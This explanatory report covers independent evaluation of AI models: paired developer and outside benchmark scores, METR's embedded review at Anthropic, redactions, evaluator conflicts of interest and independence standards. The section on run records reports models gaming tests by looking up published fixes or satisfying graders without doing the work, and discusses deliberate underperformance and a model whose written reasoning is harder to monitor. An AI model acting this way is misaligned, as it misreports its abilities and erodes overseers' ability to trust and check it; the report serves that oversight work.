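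Anyone with the money can repeat a public test without asking the developer. When tasks are unpublished, models are less likely to have been trained on the answers, but readers have to trust the tester's description of the tasks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has opened a testing program with unpublished data, according to CDO Magazine. Developers can submit models, and NIST scores them all on the same data, which it keeps out of training. A review of a developer's internal data can reveal the most, but the developer decides what the reviewers see.

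It is harder to say whether scores produced by a competitor are independent. OpenAI writes in a footnote that it "independently evaluated all Claude models" on HealthBench Professional. The evaluation was independent of Anthropic, but OpenAI sells a rival product and used one of its own models as the grader.

### Two scores for the same model

Most of the available pairs of first-party and outside scores concern OpenAI's models:

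| Model and benchmark | Developer's score | Outside score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 58.2% (public leaderboard) | +0.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 59.1% (Artificial Analysis) | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 39.9% (Artificial Analysis) | +2.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSWE v1.1 | 73.7% | 73.8% (OpenAI's table) | +0.1 |
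| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 53.3% (Cognition) | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory settings | 99.9% | 99.9% (ARC Prize) | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness | 99.9% | 62.7% (ARC Prize) | −37.2 |

In every row but the last, the outside score is equal to the developer's or slightly higher, so these pairs give no sign that OpenAI or Google inflated its numbers. Chance can explain the gaps on Terminal-Bench. Both testers used the same 66 tasks, so only the variation between runs matters. The leaderboard lists that margin as ±2.8 points for Astra. If other runs are about as precise, the margin for the difference between two runs is √2 × 2.8, or about 4 points. OpenAI says it tests its models in a research environment or through its programming interface, and that the output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's.

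The two exact matches are weaker confirmation than they seem. If repeated runs of a model vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, two runs will match to a tenth of a point only about 3% of the time. The 53.3% on FrontierCode is therefore probably one run that appears in two tables. The 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 also seems to be a single result, from ARC Prize's run at the high effort setting.

The 37-point gap comes from the harness. Astra's other results with the standard harness show that the effort setting can matter as much. If a developer publishes results from its best setting and an outsider tests a lower one, their scores could differ by tens of points even if neither made a mistake.

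Outsiders could run all these benchmarks, so a developer that inflated a score would risk exposure. OpenAI's internal benchmarks have no outside scores to compare with the company's own. Honest reporting on public tests is some reason to trust a company's private tests, but it can't show whether the private tasks are fair to other companies' models.

### Reading the record of a run

Rerunning a test with the same grader will usually repeat the grader's mistakes. Many evaluators therefore also read the record of a run, which contains the model's messages and tool calls and sometimes its reasoning. An agent can pass by finding the published answer instead of working it out, or by satisfying the grading program without doing the job, and the score alone doesn't distinguish these passes from any others.

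Cheating is common enough to matter. Liu and Han found that models with internet access downloaded the real fixes. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning uncovered many cases of cheating.

Evaluators then have to decide how to score the answers a model looked up. Suppose model A passes 60 of 100 tasks, but the records show that it looked up nine of the answers, while model B passes 55 without looking anything up. If the evaluator counts the nine as failures, A falls to 51% and B leads. If the evaluator discards them, A has 51 passes out of 91, or 56%, and stays ahead by a point. Counting them as failures is a little harsh, since A might have solved some of them unaided. Discarding them is probably too generous, because a model is more likely to look for an answer when a task is hard. The best solution is to close the loophole and rerun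 the tasks, as Liu and Han did by cutting off internet access.

Records can also show that a score is too low. A model that deliberately did badly on a test would get the same low score in every rerun. METR concluded from GPT-5's reasoning that the model was unlikely to be doing this. METR also had OpenAI fill in an "assurance checklist" of questions, and the answers made it more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. An evaluator with only public access can't require a developer to answer questions, and may see a model's actions but not its full reasoning.

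A model's written reasoning may become less useful as evidence. OpenAI says Astra has become harder to monitor because it has more control over what it writes on simple tasks and needs fewer written steps. OpenAI also says Astra still seems to have trouble hiding the reasoning that complex tasks require. If so, reviewers should learn more from the model's reasoning on long agent tasks than on short questions.

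### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the most extensive outside review of the year, which dealt with how fast Anthropic's models were improving and only indirectly with how they rank. A METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff was at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. It held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

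Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try unreleased models. METR therefore analyzed Anthropic's own test results for those models rather than rerunning the tests.

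The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, so 12 months at the new pace equal about 23 at the old one. The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

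The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the second is true, rankings based on public benchmarks would understate how strong Claude models are relative to their rivals.

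METR's overall judgment also rests on evidence outside the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI's help.

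Internal access clearly added information that the public statement lacked. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated from one of the private report's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. The public wording was consistent with these numbers, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a much smaller speed-up. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

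In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and that the survey was too small and coarse to support Anthropic's conclusion. It still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

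### What readers of the assessment can check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. Its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

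Outsiders can check the part of the index that comes from released models, but that part supports a weaker conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The recent internal models make that hard to believe, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, but outsiders can't test those models. Outsiders also can't check how METR arrived at 80% for the contribution of AI, because Anthropic redacted the reasons, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the project or see the unredacted report.

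Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that many of its conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of what speeds up its research would be valuable to a competitor. But Anthropic could also use the same right to redact facts that are merely embarrassing, and a reader can't tell which kind of information was removed.

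Anthropic also influenced what METR examined. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. The public therefore has only Anthropic's own account of that division, though this doesn't weaken the estimate of 1.9.

A second evaluator with the same access could test METR's judgment without publishing secrets. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should obtain the full report. Until someone else sees the evidence, the public has METR's opinion, a partial calculation, and a list of what is missing. That is much better than a claim from Anthropic alone, but others can't reproduce the result.

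### Ties between evaluators and developers

AP (2026) calls METR "an independent monitoring group". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published before the assessment, disputes that independence. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated people at the audited company would normally have a conflict of interest.

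METR and Anthropic have partly addressed concerns about conflicts of interest. METR took no payment for the assessment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. It is also working with other outside evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

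METR's published conclusions are better evidence of independence than these assurances. They include its criticism in May and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The finding of rapid progress is weaker evidence of independence, because a company that sells AI models may welcome it, and Anthropic's chief executive had already argued that AI was increasingly building its successors.

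Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. Even an unpaid evaluator faces this pressure if it relies on early access to unreleased models. A firm that buys access through the public interface, however, can publish an unfavorable score and still test the next model.

The terms of access have changed over time. When METR reviewed GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI checked the report before publication. Lucas Sato of METR said the redactions did not affect its conclusions or tone, and defended the arrangement as reasonable for a report not meant as formal oversight. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's October 2026 review of another part of its risk report, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and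 Barnes, 2026). Anthropic made no redactions to that review, which METR based solely on the internal version of the risk report. For the November assessment, METR had much deeper access and an explicit right to disclose redactions, but it could publish a smaller share of its evidence. Seeing more confidential material may limit how much of its reasoning an evaluator can show.

Some benchmark makers also have financial ties to AI companies. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and ARC Prize's donors include AI companies. Such ties don't show that a score is wrong. They matter least when other people can rerun the test and most when the tasks or the grading are private.

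In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that safety claims still depend on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. This would address who chooses and pays evaluators, but they would still need some right to see a developer's internal data, one that the developer couldn't withdraw.

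### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have begun to write rules for their own independence. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Transluce, the nonprofit evaluator that founded and chairs the forum, describes AEF-1 in *Governance* as a standard and checklist.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that evaluators with serious conflicts of interest could still meet the standard. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard requires an evaluator to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company under review, but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Donors can also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. As an example, Bak-Coleman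 imagines an evaluator who reviews his sister's AI company, in which their father has invested, using money from the father's charity. During the evaluation, the sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

Job offers are a real problem, since a member of METR's assessment team received one. METR's disclosure went further than the employment check that Bak-Coleman describes. A stricter standard could require such disclosures from everyone and also cover donors' investments. The risk of losing future access is harder to address, because a developer can stop inviting an evaluator without giving a reason, and a checklist for evaluators can't prevent that.

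*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum in September, addresses some of these weaknesses by making demands of developers as well. The letter asks them to work with several evaluators and to let those evaluators explain where they disagree. It also says that evaluators must have full editorial control, and that frontier AI companies may not own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on their findings. METR's assessment appears to meet the condition on payment. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic decided which evidence it could publish, so whether METR had full editorial control depends on whether the phrase covers that decision.

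In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) issued best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators. Its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

### What a rerun leaves open

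The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists three uses of outside assessment: confirming a developer's claims, adding an independent method, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. An exact rerun can only confirm claims. If an outsider uses the same tasks, harness, effort setting and grader and gets about the same result, that confirms the reported score but doesn't show whether the test measures useful work.

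On SWE-bench Verified, for example, anyone could have confirmed the models' scores, but maintainers had to judge the passing patches to show that many weren't fit to merge.

A claim can also be too broad even when the score behind it is correct. Oh applied the three checks for a fragile lead to the top models on ten public leaderboards in several fields of AI. The lead had to survive the removal of some tasks, it had to be more than negligible compared with the variation between tasks, and the leader had to win more than 60% of the tasks. In more than half of the comparisons, the leader failed at least one check. Suppose a model beats its rival by 30 points on one test and loses four others by 5 points each. It leads by 2 points on average, and a perfect rerun of the tests would confirm that lead, but a buyer whose work resembles any of the four tests it lost should choose the rival.

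METR's assessment has the same limitation, even though METR had access to internal data. The AECI consists of benchmarks on well-specified tasks. Many of these benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and METR considers their link to broader real-world ability uncertain. By contrast, Epoch AI's test of its own jobs uses work that an employer needs done, but an outsider would struggle to reproduce the scores.
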